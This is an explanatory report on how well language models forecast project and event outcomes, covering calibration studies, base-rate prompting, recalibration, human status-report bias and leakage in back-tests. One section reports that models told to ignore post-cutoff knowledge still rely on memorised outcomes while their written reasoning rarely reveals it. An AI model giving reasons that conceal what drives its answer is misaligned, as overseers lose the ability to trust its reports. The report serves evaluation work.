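Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120, meaning that its stated probabilities missed the observed rates by 12 percentage points on average. The other four models scored between 0.284 and 0.395. GPT-5.2 was the worst, although it ran in an extended reasoning mode and used about nine times as many tokens as Claude. Claude also had the only positive skill score against the base rate, at 5.7%, while GPT-5.2's was −80%.

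The answer format that spoiled GPT-5.2's score also affected three other models. A model that answers "no" should normally give a probability of "yes" below 50, but only Claude did so consistently.

| Model | Answered "no" | Gave a number below 50 | Average confidence | Share of answers right | Brier score, published | Brier score, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 0.227 | about 0.22 |
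| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 0.339 | about 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 0.347 | about 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 0.433 | about 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 0.346 | about 0.26 |

The last column estimates the scores if each number expressed confidence in the model's own answer, with a "no" at 10 counting as 90% confidence in "no". Nel's published averages are enough to calculate these scores. If c is the confidence and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of (c − r)². This equals the average of c², minus twice the average of c × r, plus the share of right answers. For GPT-5.2 this is 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653, or 0.247.

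A forecast that always gives the 40% base rate scores 0.24. On this reading, Claude and DeepSeek beat the base rate by nearly a tenth, Kimi matches it, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 are slightly worse. All five models are still overconfident, by 5 to 16 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, its answer was wrong 28% of the time.

### Does longer reasoning make calibration worse?

The three models that Nel lists as using extended reasoning were overconfident by 12 to 16 points, and the other two by 5 and 9. But these models come from different companies and differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. A better test is to run the same model with and without extended reasoning.

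In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-30B up to 16 published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The model did better when it reasoned in writing first, and it gave less excess weight to whichever result came first. After they trained it on the Brier score, written reasoning no longer helped.

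Igoe and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the base rate's 0.25. Their probabilities were too low, whereas narrative reasoning would be expected to make them too high. The test set may partly explain this, because exactly half of its hypotheses were true by design. A model that has learned that most proposed effects turn out to be absent would look too pessimistic on such a set.

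Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success on long coding tasks, and sometimes worse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a possible cause. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and giving no reward for wrong ones. This doesn't penalize confident errors more than cautious ones, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

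Nobody appears to have repeated KalshiBench on the 2026 models. The later studies do not show that reasoning in itself causes overconfidence, and the effect seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

### How can a story inflate a probability?

The inside view of a project starts from its particulars, such as the plan, the team and the remaining steps, while the outside view starts from the record of similar projects. Daniel Kahneman described a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After the members gave their estimates, one of them recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

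Status updates encourage the inside view because they are stories about one project. A story can make a forecast too high in at least three ways.

Adding details to a scenario makes it sound more plausible, although each new condition can only make it less likely. Suppose a release will be on time if the supplier delivers (90%), the tests pass (85%), security approves it (90%) and the lead engineer stays (95%), where each probability is conditional on the earlier steps going well. Each step is likely, but the chance of all four is only about 65%.

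In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Of the students they asked, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's estimates were typically about three times as high.

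A forecaster with a story in mind may look for facts that fit it. Even if the forecaster is unbiased, the records can be one-sided, because people write about things that happen and rarely report that nothing happened.

In *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted about 34 days and took about 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. When people thought aloud about such predictions, they mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long earlier work had taken. They underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

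### Which of these mechanisms appear in language models?

Language models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy in its plain form. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of events in which one event included the other. The models rated the narrower event as more likely in 0% to 10% of cases.

Language models give much less consistent probabilities when they are asked each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search whether an event would happen and, in a separate run, whether it would not. The sum of the two probabilities was typically about 22 points away from 100%. When the questions covered a full set of alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum was typically 47 points away. If a project office asks separately about each possible delivery quarter,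 it should check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Adding text can also raise forecasts too far. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, had small models forecast 500 public questions with and without real news articles from before the forecast date. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes. Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast was already 33% without news, and it rose to 49% with news. The news did contain some information, since the AUC rose slightly from 0.707 to 0.722, but the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127.

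Lu and Zhang then added five balanced artificial articles per question. Of these studies, this comes closest to adding narrative without adding evidence for either side. The average forecast rose another 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

Stronger models also react too much to single pieces of evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far it should have moved them, based on how often such hypotheses were true. Every model overreacted. Qwen3, without training or written reasoning, made updates that were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, but still more than the best model that Igoe and colleagues trained.

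Cho and Koshiyama varied a single sentence of background, such as whether a startup founder had ten years of experience or none. Forecasts were higher with the favorable version, by 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't show overreaction, because experience is a real reason to change a forecast and the scenarios have no outcomes to check against. More worrying, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases when the evidence got steadily stronger.

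An example from Kevin Murphy, who built the BLF agent, shows how a story can displace a base rate. The agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, it first gave a probability of 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after finding the presidential order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. It finally lowered the forecast to 28% because WorldAtlas uses static map images, which can take years to update. The other four runs missed this point and averaged about 64%. The site did not make the change in time.

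In that run, the same written reasoning both misled the agent and corrected it. Yuan and colleagues measured the value of such reasoning by training a second model to revise groups of related forecasts. The revision cut the Brier score by 9.3% when the second model was given the first model's written reasoning, but by only 2.7% when it was given just the probabilities.

None of these experiments gives a model a project's base rate and then varies only how persuasively a status update is written. An organization could run that test by rewriting old updates in a neutral tone, keeping every fact, and comparing the model's forecasts from the two versions.

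### Do models inherit human optimism?

Cho and Koshiyama report that 14 of the 16 models they tested were optimistic, but their measure can't show this. For each of 60 scenarios, they asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their bias score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

which is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure scores +20, although it favors neither. One that gives 80% to success and 20% to failure scores 0, even if half of such ventures fail.

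A positive score therefore means that a model overrates whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because it gave average probabilities of about 57% for success and 56% for failure. If a manager asked GPT-5.4, which scored +10, for the chance that a project will finish on time and then for the chance that it won't, the answers would add up to about 110%. Asking both ways and averaging the two implied probabilities of finishing on time cancels this error.

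Tests with real outcomes have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Models overrate their own chance of success. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. In another experiment, they offered models contracts with a 50% chance of success, where a success earned a dollar and a failure lost one. After eight contracts, with the results in the prompt, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and earned more.

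When the researchers asked for a new estimate after every action on longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An organization may have a similar problem if it asks the agent doing a project whether the project will succeed.

Larger models tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people underestimate it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports estimates four to seven times too long, but only the two larger models overestimated. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, while two small open models underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times. The larger models' estimates were typical of how long a person would take, although the models finished the tasks in seconds.

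Newer agents' forecasts are closer to the truth. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents forecast their own running time on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about 3 times the actual time, GPT-6 Astra's 1.4 times and Claude Fable 5.1's 1.3 times. Individual forecasts were much less accurate than these averages suggest, and even Fable 5.1's were typically too long or too short by a factor of 2.6.

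The models that Fezzi tested were too pessimistic about cancer trials, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too pessimistic about biological hypotheses. Only some of these errors were cases of overconfidence.

A wrong or missing base rate is a more likely common fault. A model asked about its own coding doesn't have its past success rate, and one asked about its own speed seems to use human durations. The initial probabilities from Lu and Zhang's small models were far above 15%, the share of questions that resolved yes. This explanation is loose, because almost any average error can be described as a wrong base rate. If it is right, giving models the correct rate should help, but the evidence on that is mixed. Because the errors differ between tasks, an organization can't reuse a correction from a published benchmark. For example, lowering probabilities because models overrate their coding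 would make the cancer-trial forecasts worse.

### Stating the base rate first

The simplest remedy is to put the base rate in the prompt and ask the model to adjust it for the circumstances of the case. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts of this kind.

When Cho and Koshiyama stated a rate in the scenario, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it correctly. This was an easy test because the scenario gave no reason to depart from the rate. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias, without giving a rate, reduced its bias score by only about a third. Igoe and colleagues told models to start from 50%, the true share in their test. This modestly improved calibration but made the models worse at ranking the hypotheses. In Murphy's test, adding the base rate for each type of question to the prompt made almost no difference to BLF,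 which could look up better data.

### Averaging several runs

The same model can give different probabilities for the same question, and averaging them removes some of the noise. The gain follows from an identity:

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the runs

Suppose three runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. The average forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36, and the difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts.

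In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging five runs gave a much lower Brier score than a single run, and averaging fifteen lowered it a little more. Averaging can't remove an error that most runs share. For the WorldAtlas question, the average of the five runs was 57%, much worse than the best run's forecast.

Models from different developers may share fewer errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined pairs of weaker models using fitted weights. In most of its 16 comparisons, the best pair beat the best single model after recalibration. The study chose both by their scores on the test questions, so both results look slightly better than they should.

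### Platt scaling

The usual rule for recalibration is Platt scaling:

corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the adjusted value back into a probability. The slope a and the shift b are the values that best fit past cases. A slope below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, a slope above 1 pushes them away from it, and b moves them all up or down. For example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the rule takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, so the corrected forecast is 75%.

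A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the organization must first limit forecasts to a range such as 2% to 98%. Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as a is positive, so the AUC doesn't change. Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of a specially trained model and, as expected, left the ranking unchanged.

In other studies, how much correction helped depended on how bad the original probabilities were. In Fezzi's cancer-trial audit, a correction rule cut DeepSeek's Brier score by a third and Claude's by a tenth. Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5 (0.7 to 1.5 points on the Brier Index) and no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system matched superforecasters when Platt scaling was applied after averaging. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts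 slightly worse.

### Shrinking toward the base rate

Shrinkage is simpler and needs only one fitted number, the weight w:

corrected p = base rate + w × (p − base rate)

A weight of 1 leaves the forecast alone, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the base rate.

Suppose a service desk wants the probability that each ticket will close within five days, and 60% of tickets do. Last quarter, a language model gave half the tickets a 90% chance and the other half 30%. Of the first half, 75% closed in time, and of the second half, 45% did. The forecasts for the two halves differed by 60 points and the outcomes by 30, so w is 30/60, or 0.5. The rule therefore moves each forecast halfway toward the 60% base rate, which turns 90% into 75% and 30% into 45%.

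This quarter, the model again gives 50 tickets a 90% chance and 50 tickets 30%. Of these, 38 and 22 close in time.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 60% for every ticket | 0.240 | 0% |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.234 | 2.5% |
| Model's probabilities, shrunk by half | 0.2145 | 10.6% |

The model could tell the two groups apart, but its raw forecasts hardly beat the base rate because it exaggerated the difference between them. If the model's average forecast also differs from the base rate, the desk should subtract that average inside the brackets instead of the base rate. This also corrects general pessimism like that in the cancer trials.

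No study described here tests this exact rule on an organization's own records. Two related methods gained little on public questions. Murphy tried pulling forecasts toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but the fitting procedure set the shrinkage to zero. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by less than 1% with James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls a group of noisy estimates toward a common value.

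### How much did each remedy gain?

The table collects the results of two studies that each tried several remedies on one set of questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Forecaster | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that stresses base rates, with fewer articles | Qwen2.5-7B with news (Lu and Zhang) | −26% |
| One forecast per article, then the median | Qwen2.5-7B with news (Lu and Zhang) | −11% |
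| Second model revises related forecasts, using their reasoning | GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs | GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that makes related forecasts consistent | GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | −2.8% |
| James–Stein shrinkage | GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | −0.9% |
| Platt scaling | GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | +1.7% |

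Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest forecaster, gained the most but still did much worse than a constant forecast of 15%. The prompt that stressed base rates was also paired with a stricter article filter, so their effects can't be separated.

For GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs gave most of the improvement that the revision method did, without needing training or past outcomes. In the revision method, one model writes related questions, GPT-5.1 forecasts all of them, and another model, trained on resolved questions, reconciles the answers. An organization with few past cases would do better to start with averaging and add shrinkage once it has enough outcomes to estimate the shrinkage weight.

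Recalibration helps little when a forecaster can't tell good cases from bad ones. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A project office that relies on teams' own promises is in a similar position. Correcting the final market prices improved the Brier score only from 0.141 to 0.139, a difference within chance. The main weakness of those prices was that they didn't separate successes from failures well, which recalibration can't fix.

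## How can the records, or a test on past records, mislead?

Recalibrating or averaging forecasts does not change the records they are based on. Staff write many of those records about their own work and sometimes make projects look healthier than they are. They also edit records after the outcome, which can make a forecaster perform better in a back-test (a test on past cases) than it will in use.

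### How often do status reports look too good?

A common estimate is that software project managers bias 60% of their status reports and are twice as likely to make a project look better than it is as to make it look worse (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007, *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*). That would make about 40% of reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

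Later accounts differ on where the 60% figure came from. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Keil and three colleagues, describes a review of the records of 56 experienced managers. But *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) traces the figure to a simulation model built on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and applies it only to high-risk projects. So the figure is probably an informed estimate, not a count of misleading reports.

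The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a more direct comparison in *IT Dashboard* (2016). It assessed the risk of 95 federal IT investments and compared the results with the agencies' own ratings. The auditors saw more risk in 60 cases, the same risk in 22 and less in 13. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the counts by color were:

| Rating | Agencies | GAO |
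|---|---|---|
| Green | 61 | 15 |
| Yellow | 22 | 44 |
| Red | 12 | 36 |

Rating every investment yellow would have matched GAO's ratings 44 times, twice as often as the agencies' own ratings did. But GAO's ratings are also judgments, and GAO didn't check them against how the investments turned out. Some of the gap between the agencies' ratings and GAO's came from old information rather than optimism, because the agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in the month that GAO reviewed.

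Forecasting with the past on-time share for each rating corrects for overly optimistic ratings on average, but it can't recover the information that teams leave out of them. Suppose 60 of 100 projects are healthy and have a 90% chance of finishing on time, while the other 40 are in trouble and have a 30% chance. If every team reports honestly, forecasts based on the ratings have a Brier score of 0.138, a 39% improvement over always forecasting the base rate of 66%. If half of the troubled teams report green, 75% of green projects finish on time. Forecasting 75% for them is perfectly calibrated, but the overall Brier score rises to 0.192 and the improvement falls to 14%.

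### Why do people hold back bad news?

Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight board could stop a project's funding. When the study began, the board rated eight of the projects green and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine projects. The table shows how some of this misreporting would affect a forecaster.

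| What project staff did | What a forecaster would find in the records |
|---|---|
| Answered only the auditors' exact questions | Updates with important facts missing |
| Reported delays without explaining them | No sign that the project had spent half its vendor budget on a tenth of the functions |
| Cut functions from releases to meet deadlines | Releases delivered on time |
| Reported unfinished work as complete and moved the rest to a "phase 2" | A completed project |
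| Reclassified a forgotten $500,000 cost as an operating expense | A project within its budget |

Cutting functions and inventing a second phase also distort the outcomes used to score forecasts. If a project met its deadline this way, a model that predicted on-time delivery would get full credit, although the work was not finished.

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, which draws on 14 studies, reports that employees misreport a project's status because they fear blame and hope to fix problems before anyone notices. They were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it and thought they still had time to correct it. A survey of about 250 members of state project teams suggested that risk-takers and people with high career ambitions misreport more. Project managers also said they would be less truthful about a project that a senior executive had championed.

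*Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. If this holds elsewhere, status data are least reliable for the projects an organization most wants to forecast.

More auditing can make misreporting worse. In five of the nine state projects, Keil and colleagues saw a full cycle in which staff thought the auditors were unfair and became more defensive, and the auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and increased their scrutiny. Staff on the one project without misreporting had agreed with the auditors beforehand on what to report. The oversight board sponsored the study, which covers a single state, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

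Staff may react in a similar way if they learn that a model reads their updates and flags their projects. A back-test would not show this, because staff wrote the old updates before the model was in use.

### Can a model find the trouble in the text?

An organization's status data can omit a warning that appears in another document. The US government's health insurance website failed at its launch in October 2013. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning that March, but lawmakers said they were told as late as September that the project was on track. MeriTalk notes that the federal dashboard listed the project as healthy. A model would have needed the consultants' report, not just the dashboard, to find the warning.

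Language models are good at finding problems that the writer has described. Pal, Murguia and Middleton, in *Automatic Inference of Construction Delays through Analysis of Weekly Progress Reports*, had GPT-3.5 read 44 weekly reports on the construction of a London office complex. The model listed 562 issues and sorted each into one of ten causes of delay, such as materials, labor or weather. Its average F1 score was 0.93 on 157 issues that the researchers had also sorted by hand.

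The model organized problems and lost days that site staff had already written down, which is extraction rather than forecasting. The study doesn't test whether the issues in one week's report predict the delay in the next, or whether staff reported honestly. Its estimates of how much delay each cause produced are also rough, because they assume that every issue in a week caused the same amount of delay. If a site lost four days in a week and three of that week's five issues concerned planning, the method assigns 2.4 days to planning.

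Extraction can still help a forecast by supplying inputs to a numerical method. *Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports*, a study at Hitachi, used a date-finding program and a list of keywords to extract events from sales staff's reports. The study measured a salesperson's confidence by the share of positive sentences and by how the expected closing date compared with the scheduled one. Because that confidence might be unjustified, the researchers added the sale's stage and the days left until the scheduled date. A conventional model with these inputs had 16% less error than one that used only the planned duration and the budget. It also beat language models that forecast the delay directly from the reports, although confidentiality limited the researchers to models they could run themselves.

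Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Cost Management Analysis*, had less success with about 4,000 delays to New York City construction projects. Their best model explained only 9% of the variation in the length of a delay. Adding the tone and topics of the written descriptions helped slightly. Another model, which predicted whether a project would be delayed, was right 85% of the time, but its F1 score for the positive class was zero, meaning it never correctly identified a case of that class. Always predicting the other class would have been at least as accurate.

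None of these studies tests whether a model can spot an update that is too optimistic. An organization that audits some of its projects could test this by having a model rate those projects from the staff's updates alone, then comparing both the model's and the staff's ratings with the auditors' ratings. The baselines should include a constant rating, because rating every project yellow would have done well in GAO's audit.

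### How does a later edit give away the answer?

Suppose a project is due on 30 April. In late April, the team moves the due date to 31 July, and it finishes on 28 July. A year later, someone back-tests a model by asking it to forecast the project as of 1 April.

| Field | On 1 April | In the archive a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Due date | 30 April | 31 July |
| Status | In progress | Complete |
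| Finish date | Blank | 28 July |

Even if a test hides a project's status and finish date, an archived due date that was revised later can reveal roughly when the project finished. Copying the archived due date gives a forecast that is wrong by three days, whereas the due date that staff had on 1 April was wrong by 89 days. The archive also counts the project as on time, so a model that correctly predicted a delay would lose points.

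On the London project, the accumulated delay reached 87 days by week 59, and the builders switched to a revised schedule in week 60. The weekly reports preserve this history because each is a separate dated document, but a register that keeps only the current plan would have lost it. One of the state IT projects that Keil and colleagues studied also reset its milestones several times.

Text can leak in the same way. Staff wrote the New York delay descriptions after the delays had occurred, so Yu and colleagues didn't use them to predict whether a new project would be delayed. The enrollment field that inflated the scores in Fezzi's cancer trials was a similar leak. Forecasters can prevent these leaks by using the system's change history to rebuild each record as it stood on the forecast date, and by leaving out any field whose history is lost.

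### Missing and repeated cases

Archives often lack records of the work that went worst. Suppose an organization starts 100 projects, cancels 20 and deletes their records, and 60 of the other 80 finish on time. The archive shows an on-time rate of 75%, but only 60% of the original 100 projects finished on time. A model that forecasts 75% looks perfectly calibrated in the back-test but is 15 points too high for new projects.

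Filtering records can have the same effect as deleting them. To predict whether projects would be delayed, Yu and colleagues kept only the 97 that had started in 2020 or later and had reached the close-out phase. Their report is from July 2024, so the data can't include a project that took more than about four and a half years to reach that phase. The Hitachi study used only closed sales and predicted the gap between the scheduled and actual order dates. That gap doesn't exist for a customer who never ordered, so the forecasts apply only if the customer eventually orders.

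The choice of questions can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Fewer articles about it appear afterwards, so a test built from later news will contain few questions about it, although forecasters at the time would have faced many. A project office that writes its test questions from this year's status meetings will similarly miss the projects that nobody discusses any more.

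A back-test also overstates a forecaster's accuracy if nearly identical cases appear both in the test and among the examples the forecaster learns from. One server outage may produce 40 tickets that all close when the server comes back. If the organization splits its tickets at random between the examples and the test, the model can copy the closing time from the examples instead of predicting it. This also happens without training if the prompt includes similar finished tickets.

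The Hitachi researchers avoided the problem by putting all the forecasts for a sale in either the training data or the test data, though they assigned the sales at random and not by date. Yu and colleagues had about 4,000 delays from 735 projects. They don't report keeping each project's delays together, so their 54% accuracy at sorting delays into six length bands may be too high.

### How does the outcome reach the model?

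A language model's training data can reveal an outcome even if the question itself never appeared there, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes. Suppose the question is whether a supplier will deliver by June, and the supplier misses the date and goes bankrupt in August. If the training data include articles about the bankruptcy, the model has good evidence that the delivery was late, even if the data never mention the delivery. The paper defines the resulting distortion as the amount by which a back-test understates the error the model would have made using only information available on the forecast date.

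Web search can also leak later information into a test on past records, even when results are restricted by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with the leakiest ones.

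One cause was that website owners had updated pages after the date the search engine recorded. The same can easily happen in a company wiki, where a page from 2024 may contain a paragraph someone added in 2026.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) looked for leaks by splitting a model's written reasons into claims and dating each one. It found substantial leaks with both ordinary prompting and unfiltered search. This method can miss leaks, because a model may use information that doesn't appear in its reasons.

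### Does it help to tell a model to ignore what it knows?

Many back-tests rely on telling the model to use no knowledge from after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this in January 2026 with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023.

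Metaculus users found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so a model should do about equally well on both if the instruction works. Without the instruction, models did much better on the older questions. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage, and the rest very probably comes from memory.

A comparison of two models supports this. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. They scored 0.136 and 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

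The written reasoning of models trained to reason at length visibly broke the date rule in only about 1% of answers, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the old questions than other models did (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score). An organization therefore can't confirm that a back-test is sound just by checking the model's explanations for forbidden facts.

### Fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, developed a check that needs no outcomes. It works as follows:

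1. Write a prompt with economic statistics from a past date. In their example, the date is 15 May 2005, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%.
2. Tell the model to use no other knowledge from after a much earlier date, here 15 May 2002, and to forecast the interest rate a year ahead.
3. Write a second prompt with the same statistics and the same 2002 limit, but give the current date as 15 February 2030.
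4. Run both prompts many times and compare the two sets of forecasts.

A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so the two sets should be similar. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably using knowledge of what happened after 2005.

A second version of the test sets the knowledge limit at the forecast date. This can also detect context bias, which arises when a model's training data covers the circumstances of a past date far more fully than it will cover the present when someone uses the model. Even a model that retained no information about outcomes could then forecast better in a back-test than in use.

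Eliseev and Seleznev tried both versions on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and growth. No model passed either version. In one example with the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 forecast an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006, the level the rate reached that month. Its explanation relied on how quickly the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s. The argument was sensible, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the model had remembered the answer.

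Failing the test doesn't prove that a model remembers outcomes. The date alone could affect a forecast, for example if the model associates 2030 with science fiction. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit close to the models' release and compared forecasts for different future dates. Those differences were mostly much smaller. Passing doesn't prove that a model isn't using later knowledge either, because that knowledge could influence both sets of forecasts equally.

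### Does a good memory go with good forecasts?

A model's memory of past events can also affect its forecasts of new ones. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. They compared each model's forecasts on newer questions with its recall of the ten old questions with the most similar wording.

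Models forecast better when they accurately recalled similar old questions. Wrong recall was associated with larger errors than no recall. Compared with partly correct recall of all ten old questions, squared error was about 0.20 higher when a model recalled all ten wrongly and about 0.07 higher when it recalled none. The relationship disappeared when unrelated questions replaced the similar ones.

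The study can't show that poor recall causes poor forecasts, since having little training data on a subject could cause both. For markets that were still open, the researchers scored forecasts by their distance from the market price, not from the outcome, so any disagreement with the crowd counted as an error.

An organization can still use the method as a diagnostic. Before relying on a model to forecast a software migration, a project office could ask it how several well-known public migrations turned out. Confident wrong answers would be a reason to distrust its forecasts about similar projects. Fezzi's audit showed that asking the model whether it knows a case is no substitute for this check.

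### Which problems shrink for private records?

A model can't remember the outcome of an internal ticket that was never in its training data, so direct recall should be a much smaller problem for private records. The results from Li, Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Models told to ignore later knowledge still had an advantage on old questions, of 0.111 in Brier score for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business. The researchers suggest that models remember heavily reported events best, though they didn't test this.

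Some organizational records are public, however, so a model may have seen them in training. British ministries publish their project registers, open-source teams publish their trackers, and newspapers report on large failures. An organization can also cause this problem by fine-tuning a model on its whole archive and then testing it on cases from that archive.

Even a test on strictly private records can mislead, because a model may have learned about later public events from its training data. In the New York data, the number of ongoing delays rose very steeply around March 2020, when the pandemic began. A current model asked to forecast, as of January 2020, whether a building will open that summer has already been trained on text about the pandemic. It could predict a delay for every project and score well without any information about the individual projects. A supplier's bankruptcy or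 the end of support for a software product can cause the same problem.

An organization can check for this effect in private records with a fake date test. The organization compares the model's forecasts from a record with its real dates to forecasts from the same record with every date moved several years into the future. Only the year should change, because changing the month would also change the season, which could legitimately affect the forecast.

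Edited fields, missing cancellations, repeated cases and overly optimistic reports are just as serious in private records, and some may be harder to notice because no outsider can check the records. These problems affect the baselines too, and a leak can favor the baseline, as the enrollment field did in Fezzi's audit. An organization therefore can't assume that a leak affects all methods equally just because they used the same records.

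## How should an organization test such forecasts before relying on them?

To find out whether a language model beats simple statistical baselines, an organization has to score both on its own cases. Back-tests are quick, but they can make a model look better than it is. The procedure below uses them to reject bad models. It bases the main decision on a prospective test, in which staff log forecasts before the outcomes exist. The order of the steps matters because most of them prevent choices from being made after the results are seen.

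### Write questions that a record can settle

A forecast question can be scored if it names an outcome, a date and the data field that settles it, as in "Will the project register show the payroll migration as complete on 30 June 2027?" "Will the payroll migration go well?" is too vague to score. The organization also has to decide in advance how to count awkward cases. For example, it could count a cancelled project as late, and a project that moves unfinished work into a "phase 2" as incomplete. Someone outside the project team who hasn't seen the forecasts should settle each question.

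The forecast date should leave time to act. A forecast made two days before a deadline will probably be accurate, but it won't help a manager who needs six weeks to find extra staff. Forecasting every open project on the same day each month also stops staff from picking the projects people happen to be discussing.
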